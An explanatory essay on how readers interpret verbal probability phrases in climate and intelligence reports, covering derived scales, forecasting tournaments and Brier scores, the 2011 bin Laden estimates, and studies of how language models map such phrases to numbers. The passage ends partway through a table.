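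Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which ignores the lowest and highest figures. It plots how many people gave each best estimate for two neighbouring phrases and puts the boundary where the two curves cross. They applied both methods to answers from about 340 Americans in the international climate survey.

| Phrase | Climate panel | From best estimates | From membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
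| Very likely | over 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

British and Australian respondents' interpretations of the panel's sentences fell within the panel's own bands 27 percent of the time in Britain and 25 percent in Australia, though these respondents had access to the panel's table. They fell within the bands derived from membership functions 50 and 45 percent of the time, and within those derived from best estimates 44 and 41 percent.

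Part of this gain is automatic, because a band for "very likely" that is 25 points wide will catch more answers than one that is 10 points wide. The new scale also has a serious flaw for decision makers. The researchers tested only four phrases, none of which means an even chance, so the four bands had to cover the middle of the scale. As a result, a flood with a 45 percent chance would be called "likely" even though it probably wouldn't happen. In 2016 Budescu advised the panel to keep its seven phrases, redraw the boundaries to fit ordinary usage without overlaps, and print the range every time.

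In the second half of the project, which dealt with intelligence, 34 Canadian analysts rated how well each of eleven probabilities (0 to 100 percent in steps of 10) fitted each of eight phrases. Ho and colleagues derived a scale from the ratings and checked it against the answers of 27 British analysts who had done a similar task. They compared it with the American scale and with the six-grade scale that British Defence Intelligence used at the time, since replaced by the Yardstick. The figures in brackets, from their supplement, are the share of British analysts whose reading fell inside each band.

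| Phrase | From Canadian analysts | American scale | Former British scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–10 (76%) | 1–5 (0%) | under 10 (76%) |
| Very unlikely | 10–20 (76%) | 5–20 (80%) | under 10 (72%) |
| Unlikely | 20–40 (63%) | 20–45 (63%) | 15–20 (42%) |
| Even chance | 40–50 (assumed 100%) | 45–55 (assumed 100%) | no phrase |
| Probably | 50–80 (68%) | 55–80 (84%) | 55–70 (24%) |
| Very likely | 80–90 (75%) | 80–95 (79%) | 75–85 (38%) |
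| Almost certain | 90–100 (96%) | 95–99 (12%) | over 90 (96%) |
| Published average | 79% | 53% | 56% |

The derived scale scored 79 percent, against 53 for the American scale and 56 for the British one. But the American scale's deficit comes almost entirely from its two end phrases, "remote chance" and "almost certain", and the response form may be to blame. If the British analysts also rated probabilities in steps of ten, nobody could choose a figure between 1 and 5 or between 95 and 99, the ranges for those phrases. An analyst's answer could fall there only through averaging, for example if the analyst rated 90 and 100 equally well and the researchers averaged them to 95. The 53 percent also seems to include "realistic possibility", which is not an American phrase and scored 4 percent. Without it the average would be about 60. When Ho and colleagues dropped the two end phrases from the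 comparison, the American scale scored 81 percent and the derived one 79.

In the middle of the range, the American scale already fitted how these analysts used the words, and the derived bands nearly match the official ones. The British scale of the time did not fit, mainly because its bands were narrow. Its "likely" stopped at 70 percent, while the British analysts' own figures for "likely" and "probably" averaged 74 and 79 percent.

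Wintle and colleagues used the same two methods to build a scale from the answers of 809 members of the public, who also read the American phrases much as the directive defines them. The public's bands were wider for an even chance and at the two ends. People's answers for the strongest phrases shift towards the middle, so a scale based on their answers has no words for a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. Wintle's team suggest reserving some words for the extremes anyway. A body that warns about rare disasters then has to teach its readers those words or print the numbers.

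### Phrases that point towards an event or away from it

These experiments measure whether readers arrive at the right number. Even when they do, the phrase can change their decision through its directionality. A positive phrase, such as "some chance", makes people think of reasons the event might happen, while a negative one, such as "unlikely" or "doubtful", makes them think of reasons it might not.

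The difference shows when readers complete a sentence after "because." They would naturally finish "There is some chance of an attack, because" with a reason to expect one, such as bombers moving to forward bases. They would finish "An attack is unlikely, because" with a reason to doubt it, such as bad weather or a coming summit. Yet both sentences could describe a 30 percent chance. Directionality does not depend on how high the probability is. "It is not quite certain that the bridge will hold" expresses a high probability but still makes the reader think about the bridge falling.

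Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would be effective as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probabilities.

This is what bothered Kent about calling a 30 percent danger "unlikely". At 30 percent, a commander with $100 million in aircraft at risk should move them. If he reads "unlikely" and thinks of all the reasons nothing will happen, he may leave them where they are, even if he would write down "30 percent" when asked. Analysts are supposed to leave policy to policymakers, but their phrases can imply a recommendation they never intended.

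A recent Japanese experiment shows that people differ in how much wording sways them. The University of Tokyo's *What's the chance of that?*, announced on 13 November 2026, describes work by Hidehito Honda, Hirokazu Kumazaki and Kazuhiro Ueda with 48 people with an autism spectrum disorder and 90 without. Participants imagined a friend considering an expensive migraine treatment and decided how strongly to recommend it. A doctor described the chance of success with a positive phrase ("it is possible"), a negative one ("it is unlikely to succeed") or a number ("a 30% chance"). The participants also gave a number for each phrase.

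Their decisions fell into three groups. The first, mostly people with autism, followed the positive or negative wording more than the numbers they had inferred from it. The second, mostly people without autism, followed their numbers more. A third, mixed group gave similar weight to both. The researchers warn that differences in age and intellectual ability could account for some of this, so the study is poor evidence about autism. It is better evidence that the number a reader attaches to "unlikely" is not enough to predict what that reader will do.

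It is still unclear whether printing a range beside a word stops the word from influencing decisions. Participants in Wintle's experiments and in Mandel and Irwin's gave estimates but made no decisions. Someone who sees "unlikely (20–45%)" has the figures needed for the aircraft decision, but the word may still affect the choice.

### Lines instead of words

Pictures might avoid the problems of language, and an analyst can put them directly on a map or chart. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) compared pictures with words in a study of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each participant saw charts with twelve people linked to a central point and judged how likely each person was to belong to an insurgent group. On one chart, the links carried English probability phrases, seven from the British Yardstick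 and "roughly even chance" from the American scale. On another, the links ranged from white to black, and on a third from thin to thick. Four links on each chart appeared twice, under different letters, to test whether participants answered consistently.

Words did as well as the pictures or better. The analysts' answers tracked the intended probability more closely with words than with thickness, and each analyst answered more consistently when asked again. Darkness was not clearly different from words on either measure. Disagreement between analysts was about equally bad in all three formats, and the analysts did not fully follow the official scales even when they read the official phrases.

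The researchers did not explain whether a darker or thicker line meant a higher probability, because they wanted to know what people assume. A real report could include a key, but that would be another scale, and the experiments with words suggest that readers seldom look scales up.

### The case for keeping words

Nearly every organisation that has seen this evidence still expresses probability in words, partly because words are easier to produce. Mandel and Irwin cite a count of US National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9 percent of the probability forecasts used phrases, though the forecasters had numbers from their models. They allow that words may be the right choice where ease matters more than clarity, and that an official list then at least keeps writers away from the vaguest ones. But that depends on the list, and they say the British "realistic possibility" may be among the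 worst phrases available.

In several studies that Mandel and Irwin review, people preferred to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. One researcher suggested that writers like words partly because verbal estimates are hard to check afterwards.

People use probability phrases all their lives, and Dhami and colleagues point to research showing that they cannot easily set aside their own meanings and adopt official ones. "Likely" is easy to write because it is familiar, and for the same reason readers don't stop to look up its definition.

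The strongest defence of using words is the British government's argument that they suit judgments that don't rest on quantitative data. Budescu's team accept that words can also cover honest disagreement among a report's authors, but they suspect that readers often disagree more than the authors did. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean a chance below 70 percent when they read that the late twentieth century was "very likely" the warmest half-century in 500 years. It is hard to believe that the scientists who wrote the statement had so low a chance in mind. Printing a numerical range at least lets writers choose how vague to be.

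In both Wintle's experiment and Mandel and Irwin's, people with weaker number skills interpreted the official phrases less in line with the scale. Many readers are bad with numbers, as people often argue, but those readers are also worse at using the phrases.

Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian government intelligence unit where, from 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes had analysts put a figure out of ten after each probability phrase, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, fearing that readers would take the figures for scientific measurements. Barnes reported that they got used to it and paid closer attention to their judgments. This is one manager's account of his own reform, without a comparison group, but it shows that an intelligence office can work this way for years.

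Researchers disagree about whether to keep the word when a number is given. Budescu and Ho's group would print both, because some readers prefer words and others numbers, and would let writers narrow the range when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65%–75%)". Mandel and Irwin would drop the word, citing a study of cancer treatments in which patients overestimated the risk of side effects much more when they read "common" beside "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the figure alone.

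They also warn that a reader may mistake the range in "likely (60–90%)", which defines the word, for the analyst's own margin of error. The reader might then think that an analyst who is confident in an estimate of 85 percent is unsure where between 60 and 90 percent the probability lies. Budescu's narrower ranges would avoid this if the analyst picked a new range for each judgment. The analyst would then be giving a numerical forecast, and the word beside it would mainly add a direction.

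## Forecasting with numbers instead of phrases

Participants in a forecasting tournament answer in percentages, so nobody has to interpret a probability phrase. The organisers write questions that will have a clear answer by a set date, participants enter the chance of each outcome, and afterwards the organisers work out whose forecasts came closest.

Between 2010 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran the best-known forecasting tournament on world politics. Several teams of researchers competed to produce the most accurate forecasts, and the Good Judgment Project won, as Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz recount in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022). Its leaders, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited volunteers, had some work alone and others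 in teams, and gave some about an hour's training. The questions included who would win Russia's presidential election in 2012 and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. Each year the team named the best 2 percent of the volunteers "superforecasters", and they generally stayed ahead in later years.

### The Brier score

To rank forecasters, the organisers must compare a percentage with an event that either happened or didn't. They usually use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1.

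Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, give the example of a forecaster who puts a 60 percent chance on Bashar al-Assad losing the Syrian presidency by the end of 2018. The score is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if Assad loses the presidency, and (0 − 0.6)², or 0.36, if he keeps it. Assad was still president at the end of 2018, so this forecaster would have scored 0.36, and one who had said 20 percent would have scored 0.04. Answering 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, a useful benchmark. For a question with several possible outcomes, such as an election with four candidates, the scorer averages the squared distances over all of them.

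People get the best expected score by entering what they really think. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance, and enters 70, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Entering 90 to sound bold worsens the expected score to 0.25, and so does entering 50 to be safe. The increase is the square of the difference between the real belief and the number entered, here 0.2², or 0.04.

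Under the same rule, rounding a forecast does the most harm when the forecaster can correctly tell that an event is almost certain or almost impossible. If a forecaster is right to give an event a 70 percent chance, rounding to 75 percent raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.2125, which is about 1 percent worse. If the forecaster is right to give an event a 2 percent chance, rounding to 25 percent, the middle of everything below an even chance, raises the expected score from 0.0196 to 0.0725, which is nearly four times as bad.

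### How much accuracy rounding destroys

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, worked with Mellers, Tetlock and others to measure this loss on 888,328 real forecasts, which 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. Their conference draft, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), used 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions.

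The researchers moved each numerical forecast to the midpoint of the band it fell in and scored it again. They could not simply compare people who used words with people who used numbers, because a phrase like "high confidence" could mean 70 percent or 90 and so cannot be scored.

The researchers tried four sets of bands. Two of the sets have seven bands each, equal in width in one and following Directive 203 in the other. Another has two bands, above and below 50 percent, to represent verbs such as "we judge", which show only that the writer thinks a statement is probably true. The last has three bands, to represent low, moderate and high confidence, which analysts often use as if they were degrees of likelihood. The American agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a seven-grade scale of probability phrases, but its key judgments used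 none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence".

The table shows how much worse each group's Brier score became, on average, after rounding.

| Group | Average score before rounding | Directive 203 bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
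| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding. Their average losses look very large partly because of questions on which they had been almost perfect. A forecast of 1 percent for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001, and rounding it to 25 percent makes the score 625 times worse. The median losses, which are a fairer guide, were 1.7 percent with the Directive 203 bands, 10.2 percent with seven equal bands, 54.7 percent with three and 141.7 percent with two.

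Friedman and his co-authors concluded that vague language consistently loses information. The case is overwhelming for verbs and confidence levels, but for Directive 203 it is much weaker than their wording suggests. A loss of 0.7 percent would turn a score of 0.153 into about 0.154. In the 2015 draft, rounding to the official bands made scores worse on 72 percent of questions, so the loss is consistent, but it is tiny for most forecasters.

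However, the calculation assumes that readers know the official band for every phrase and take its midpoint. The experiments on official scales show that many readers don't. The loss in the table comes only from having seven grades, and the loss in a real report is larger when readers attach the wrong numbers to the phrases.

The study also bears on Kent's division of his colleagues into "poets" and "mathematicians". Once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy, forecasters' education, skill with numbers and style of thinking did not predict how finely they could usefully divide the scale, but an hour of training did, and so did working in a team. On average, superforecasters could reliably use about eleven grades, the number that Kent and Foster had started with and given up. But people who hate putting numbers on their judgments presumably don't volunteer for a forecasting tournament,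 so the poets may be missing from the sample.

The forecasts all concerned future events, on average 76 days ahead. They provide little evidence about judgments of events several years away or of present facts, such as whether an existing airfield is military.

### Scoring a report written in phrases

Scoring a forecast requires knowing what event it refers to and what probability the writer gave it. Intelligence reports often leave both unclear. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, made up a typical passage in which analysts assess "with moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread internal violence in the next year. The analysts also cannot rule out that one armed group might confront another, which could lead to widespread fighting. Later events could not show whether this was right, because the analysts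 didn't define "widespread" or say what level of risk they were comparing with, and "cannot rule out" could mean 5 percent or 40.

Stastny and Lehner took 41 real reports on sensitive topics, each agreed on by expert analysts from several agencies, and turned their forecasts into 99 questions, most of them precise. The question for the made-up passage would be whether the two groups would have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014, meaning at least 100 deaths within a week and at least ten on each side. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports then read them and gave the probability they implied for each question.

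These professional readers often disagreed. At least two of them answered each of 83 questions, and on 22 of these their figures differed by 50 points or more. The members of Kent's Board had differed by as much as 60 points over a sentence about Yugoslavia, even though they had written it themselves.

The researchers also put the questions to the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on the agencies' classified network. Participants traded shares in events using points instead of money, and the price served as a forecast. Counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the market's probabilities were off by 0.302 on average, and the probabilities that readers took from the reports were off by 0.416. Answering 50 percent every time would give 0.5. Of the 24 events that readers took the reports to rate at 60 to 80 percent, only eight happened. The market's forecasts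 in that range were also too high, with four of 15 events happening.

The market had newer information because its questions opened weeks or months after the reports came out, but this probably doesn't explain its lead. Newer information should have helped more after a longer delay, yet the lead was largest for questions that opened within 35 days and nearly vanished for those that opened after more than 50.

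It is harder to tell how much of the error came from the reports' authors. The readers had to give their own forecasts before reading, and in 61 percent of cases their interpretation of the report leaned the same way as their own opinion. Their own forecasts were also more accurate than their interpretations, with an average error of 0.371, so some of the error may have come from translating the prose into numbers. The comparison is good evidence that readers could not agree on what the reports forecast, but it does not reliably show that the authors forecast badly.

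The reports were still useful. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the probability the report seemed to imply, and in 32 of them the new forecast was better. One reader began at 60 percent, took the report to mean 75 and then went down to 25. These readers apparently learned something from the analysis that its authors had not used in their own forecast.

Numerical probabilities make forecasts easier to score, but the predicted event can still be too vague. In a 2015 draft, Friedman and colleagues cite work by David Mandel and Alan Barnes on 2,897 Canadian intelligence forecasts, in which a third of the predicted outcomes were too vague to score.

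### False precision

Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, objects that numbers give a false impression of precision. He asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. Kent's reasoning was similar when he cut his eleven grades to five.

The tournament data contradict Lowenthal for forecasts a few months ahead. Merging 60 and 70 percent usually made forecasts less accurate, which would not happen if the difference between them were only a feeling. The volunteers also didn't overuse precise numbers. About half of their forecasts were multiples of 10, and another quarter were other multiples of 5.

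Still, Lowenthal is nearly right about ordinary forecasters, who lost less than 1 percent in accuracy when the researchers moved their figures into seven official bands. That supports rounding the numbers but not replacing them with words, since an analyst who can't tell 60 from 70 percent can write "60 to 70 percent".

Finer numbers also let analysts record small changes in their judgment. An analyst who puts the chance of an event at 30 percent and then sees a minor piece of supporting evidence might move to 32. Under Directive 203 both are "unlikely", so the phrase stays the same. Ten more such reports could raise the estimate above 50 percent, but an analyst who considered only the phrase might see no reason to change it after any one of them.

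### Numbers that look like measurements

A related fear is that readers will mistake an analyst's opinion for a measurement and act on it too readily. The National Intelligence Council gave this reason for leaving numbers out of its 2007 estimates. In January 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" in its products, although it had printed them in the 1970s.

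Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this fear on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers on advanced courses, and 3,017 Americans recruited online. The participants read invented cases, such as a plan to rescue hostages. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others that the chance was 65 percent. All participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

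Numbers did not make people more willing to act. Online, support for action was 0.45 points lower on average when the case contained numbers. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage case, support for the rescue fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The other officials, who read all the cases, showed hardly any difference in their support for action. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the fear that numbers encourage action, but weaker evidence that they make officials more cautious.

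Some of the added caution may come from how the researchers converted the words. They treated "likely" as 65 percent, but people in recent surveys take it to mean about 73 percent. Participants who read "likely" may therefore have thought the hostages' presence more probable than participants who read "65 percent" did. That can't be the whole explanation, since the online group's support was also lower with "50 percent" than with "even chance", and those mean the same to nearly everyone.

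Friedman and colleagues found that percentages have a drawback when people make estimates rather than read them. Participants answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, either in percentages or by choosing one of seven phrases. Those who used percentages were more overconfident, especially if they were bad at the task. Someone who feels nearly sure may start at 100 percent and come down only to 95, while the phrase "very likely" covers chances as low as 80 percent. The researchers think that training may correct this. An office that asks untrained analysts for percentages should expect too many answers close to 0 and 100.

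### Readers who prefer words

In *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed eight intelligence analysts and ten senior Norwegian officers, most of them generals or admirals with experience of international operations. Most of the officers preferred to receive likelihoods in words rather than numbers, but it wasn't clear how far they connected those words with the official percentages.

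But the officers did not want vague forecasts. Several thought that analysts gave them too many facts and were reluctant to make predictions, and one spoke of the importance of "daring to be explicit about uncertainties". When there was time, most wanted to see several scenarios, each with its own likelihood. Words are a poor way to compare those likelihoods. On NATO's scale, a 15 percent chance and a 35 percent chance are both "unlikely", although the second is more than twice as large.

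The interviews cover ten people from one country, but Americans have reported similar attitudes. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the agencies made so little use of crowd forecasts, and 56 percent gave answers suggesting that analysts or decision makers lacked interest in numerical probabilities. Budescu's group advise printing the figure beside the word, which would let such readers keep the words while making clear what they mean.

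### The percentages before the 2011 raid

President Obama disliked the numerical estimates he received in the spring of 2011. The CIA believed Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama had to decide whether to send special forces. According to the 2015 draft by Friedman and colleagues, the CIA first told him there was a "strong possibility" that bin Laden was there. When he pressed for something clearer, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, estimated the probability at 60 percent, and another CIA officer said 95 percent.

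Kay writes in *The Point Of Probabilities* that most other advisers put the chance at about 80 percent and some as low as 40. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) gives the lowest figure as 30 or 40 percent. Obama found the discussion confusing and later wondered whether such percentages "disguised uncertainty" instead of giving him more useful information. In slides from June 2025, the statistician David Spiegelhalter quotes him as concluding that "this is basically 50–50". Obama approved the raid, and bin Laden was there.

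The percentages caused less trouble than "strong possibility" would have. That phrase is close to the "serious possibility" of 1951, and it would have hidden a disagreement at least as wide as 60 percent against 95 percent. With the figures in front of him, Obama could ask why they differed. Morell explained that he remembered the agencies' mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which had also rested on circumstantial evidence. That reason was more useful to the President than either number, and he would not have heard it if everyone had settled on a phrase.

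Obama still needed one probability to make his decision. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single figure. Suppose one adviser says 40 percent and another says 90, and the president thinks they are equally likely to have judged the evidence correctly. The president's own probability should then be the average, 65 percent. The simple average of 95, 80, 60 and 40 percent is about 69 percent.

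In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman complained that by calling it a coin flip, Obama had in effect given most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. He would have preferred analysts to present a weighted average and state separately how confident they were in it. Friedman's arithmetic is fair, but Obama may have had a reason to go lower. The advisers were largely judging the same circumstantial evidence, so their high estimates did not independently confirm one another. The choice of average also did not affect this decision, because a president willing to act at 50 percent would have acted at 69.

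Spiegelhalter asks whether the officers should have agreed on a joint assessment beforehand. That would have spared Obama the confusion, but it could easily have hidden Morell's doubts. A joint figure, given with the range of estimates and the main reason for disagreement, would have avoided both problems.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also propose using confidence levels to show the decision maker how far new information might move the probability. The Norwegian officers wanted this too. They all said they needed to know whether more collection and analysis could change a decision, since waiting can mean missing the chance to act.

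### Analysts exposed to blame

Numbers make it easier to tell when an analyst was wrong, while a vague phrase lets a writer say later that it meant something else. Some analysts therefore worry that their managers will judge them on forecasts that looked bad afterwards. In interviews by Samotin and colleagues, bureaucratic politics was the most common obstacle to using crowd forecasts, accounting for 60 percent of the answers, though not necessarily 60 percent of the interviewees. That category includes the fear of blame, experts' wish to protect their standing, and agencies' belief that forecasting tools are somebody else's job.

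The fear is reasonable, because many people in YouGov's tennis survey would have called a forecast wrong after a single upset. Members of Congress and journalists may be no more patient with an intelligence agency.

Vague words don't reliably protect the people who write them. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. They privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable and approved the landing. It failed, and he resented the Chiefs for not expressing their doubts more clearly. Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. If the report had said 30 percent, the Chiefs could have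 pointed to it afterwards.

A fair system would judge analysts on their average Brier score over many forecasts, never on one. Kent said he would rather be a bookie than a poet, and the comparison fits because nobody expects a bookmaker to be right about every race. Managers who want analysts to give honest probabilities would have to promise in advance to judge them this way, and keep that promise after an embarrassing failure.

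### Who publishes numbers in 2025 and 2026

Forecasting platforms publish percentages. Metaculus pools its users' forecasts and shows a single figure for each yes-or-no question. On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, the price serves as the forecast. If a share that pays $1 when an event happens costs 60 cents, traders think the chance is about 60 percent. The US National Hurricane Center uses both words and numbers, rating the chance that a storm will form as "low", "medium" or "high" and adding a percentage after the word.

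Intelligence agencies still mostly express probability in phrases. Neither the UK government's March 2025 guidance nor Directive 203 requires analysts to give the numerical range beside the phrase every time.

The American agencies have also lost their main source of numerical forecasts. The prediction market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but no agency would take charge of it permanently. The National Intelligence Council tried for a time, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their research mission. Funding ended in 2020. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market, and none knew of any attempt to use the tournament's polls in a report.

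Interest in a single number continues. In November 2026, Alexander Jackisch of the Methodology Lab at the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposed a way to produce one in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026). Analysts would start from the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened in comparable cases. They would then adjust it based on their own judgment of the case, with the size of the adjustment depending on their confidence.

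Suppose that one in ten comparable military build-ups has led to an attack, and that an analyst puts the chance of an attack this time at 50 percent. If moderate confidence meant moving half the distance from 10 percent to 50, the estimate would be 30 percent. If weak evidence meant moving a quarter of the distance, it would be 20 percent. When likelihood and confidence are rated separately, readers have to work out how much low confidence should change the odds. Under Jackisch's rule, the analyst would make that adjustment before reporting the estimate.

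## Probability phrases read and written by language models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT use the probability phrases that Kent tried to standardize. A user who asks whether a treatment will work may read that improvement is "likely" and must guess the number, as the commander does with an intelligence report. Asking the chatbot for a number often fails. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, sent four chatbots questions from simulated patients about terms such as "likely" and "rare". ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5 percent of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31 percent. All four left out numbers more often when the patient sounded anxious.

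Computer scientists took up the survey lists to find out how far users can rely on such words. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to predict text. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, warn that these models are often overconfident even when their answers are doubtful. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for each piece of text, but companies usually hide those. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree, but this takes a lot of computation. Including a "probably" in the answer takes almost none, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* But to check the word against the facts, researchers must first turn it into a number, and several teams have used the University of Illinois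 survey to do this.

### The Illinois phrases as a test

Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, took the medians for the 17 Illinois phrases and added Kent's "certain" at 100 percent and "impossible" at 0 percent. They then wrote two kinds of puzzles.

One kind of test used pairs of sentences for which people had already judged how probable the second was, given the first. For example, if a man in a white shirt is taking a picture, it is 100 percent probable that a man takes a picture, so the right continuation is "It is certain that a man takes a picture". The wrong continuation used a phrase whose probability was at least 40 percentage points away, such as "unlikely". A model passed if it gave the right continuation a higher score.

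The other kind required arithmetic. Suppose one event is "likely" (70 percent) and an unconnected one is "highly likely" (90 percent). The chance that both happen is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, and the nearest phrase is "better than even" (60 percent). A harder version combined events twice. The table shows the percentage of right answers; guessing would give 50.

| | Matching a phrase to a judged probability | Combining events once | Combining events twice |
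|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 89.5 | 97 | 93.5 |
| GPT-2 | 45.6 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| RoBERTa | 53.2 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| RoBERTa after training on the same kind of puzzle | 84.4 | 97.8 | 91.1 |

GPT-2 and RoBERTa were small models from 2019. Without extra training, GPT-2 did no better than a coin toss and RoBERTa did only a little better. Training on one kind of puzzle also helped somewhat with the other. RoBERTa's score on matching rose from 53 to 61 percent after training only on single combinations. The 40-point rule made the test coarse, so a model that confused "likely" with "highly likely" could still pass.

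### Eleven phrases and nineteen models

In August 2026 Petridis and colleagues tested much stronger models and asked them for the numbers directly. They used four pairs of opposites ("certain" and "impossible", "very likely" and "very unlikely", "probable" and "improbable", "likely" and "unlikely") and three other phrases, "almost certain", "even chance" and "possible". The 19 models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small ones that anyone can download, such as Llama 3 8B. Each model rated each phrase ten times, without a surrounding sentence, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant because some models in early trials had given higher numbers to less likely events.

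On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. They gave almost exactly 0, 50 and 100 percent for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent and people at about 37. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word. The gap is smaller when the models are compared with the review of health studies that Jackson and colleagues used, in which people's average for "possible" is 43 percent.

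Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do. The paper's summary mentions this bias only for negative phrases, but the tests also showed it for positive ones such as "likely". The bias was larger for negative phrases by about 2 points on average and by under 1 point for the median model, so Petridis and colleagues treat the difference as only suggestive.

They then added up the numbers for each pair of opposites.

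| Pair | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible + certain | 98 | 99.9 |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| Improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 |
| Unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 |

The models' totals are closer to 100 than people's, but this does not mean that the models reason better about opposites, because people's totals fall short of 100 and raising both words in a pair by a few points brings the total closer to it. For "unlikely" and "likely", the models' total is about 11 points higher than people's, or roughly 5 points a word. Some of that difference may come from the age of the human figures. In Kucharski's 2026 quiz, the averages for the two words add up to about 92, only 4 points below the models' total.

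The upward shift is also absent from medical questions. When Jackson and colleagues required their four chatbots to give a number, the averages were 69 percent for "likely" and 19 for "unlikely", against 72 and 18 for people. "Possible" averaged 30, well below the human figure, and ranged from 14 for Grok 2.0 to 56 for Gemini 2.0. All four also put "common" well above 10 percent, the European Commission's official ceiling for common side effects. Like the people in Budescu's experiments, they gave a word its everyday meaning instead of its official one.

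Petridis and colleagues repeated their test and asked for a short explanation with each number. Most models became more consistent from one answer to the next, but their figures did not move closer to people's and differed more from one model to another. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same figure every time for almost every other phrase, but their figures for "possible" varied sharply when they had to explain them. Some smaller models made new kinds of errors. GPT-OSS-20B once rated "almost certain" at 1 percent because its explanation was about how rarely anyone would type the prompt's exact string of quotation marks.

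If the upward shift is real, it could mislead users. If a chatbot writes "side effects are unlikely" for a 25 percent risk, a patient who takes "unlikely" to mean 20 percent will underestimate the risk. This assumes that the way a model uses a phrase matches the number it gives when asked what the phrase means.

### From a number to a phrase and back

Petridis and colleagues drew 30 random numbers from 0 to 100 and asked each model for the word or short phrase that best described each one. In a separate query, they asked the model what number its phrase stood for. If a model described 43 as "somewhat unlikely" and then gave 35 for "somewhat unlikely", the error was 8 points. They ran every number five times, for 150 pairs of queries per model.

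A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, so a useful model has to do better. No model can reach zero error, because it has a limited number of phrases. If a model returns k different numbers, evenly spaced, each covers a stretch of the scale 100/k points wide. The average distance from the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its width, so the smallest possible average error is 25/k, or about 2.8 points for a model that returns nine different numbers.

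| Model | Different numbers returned | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
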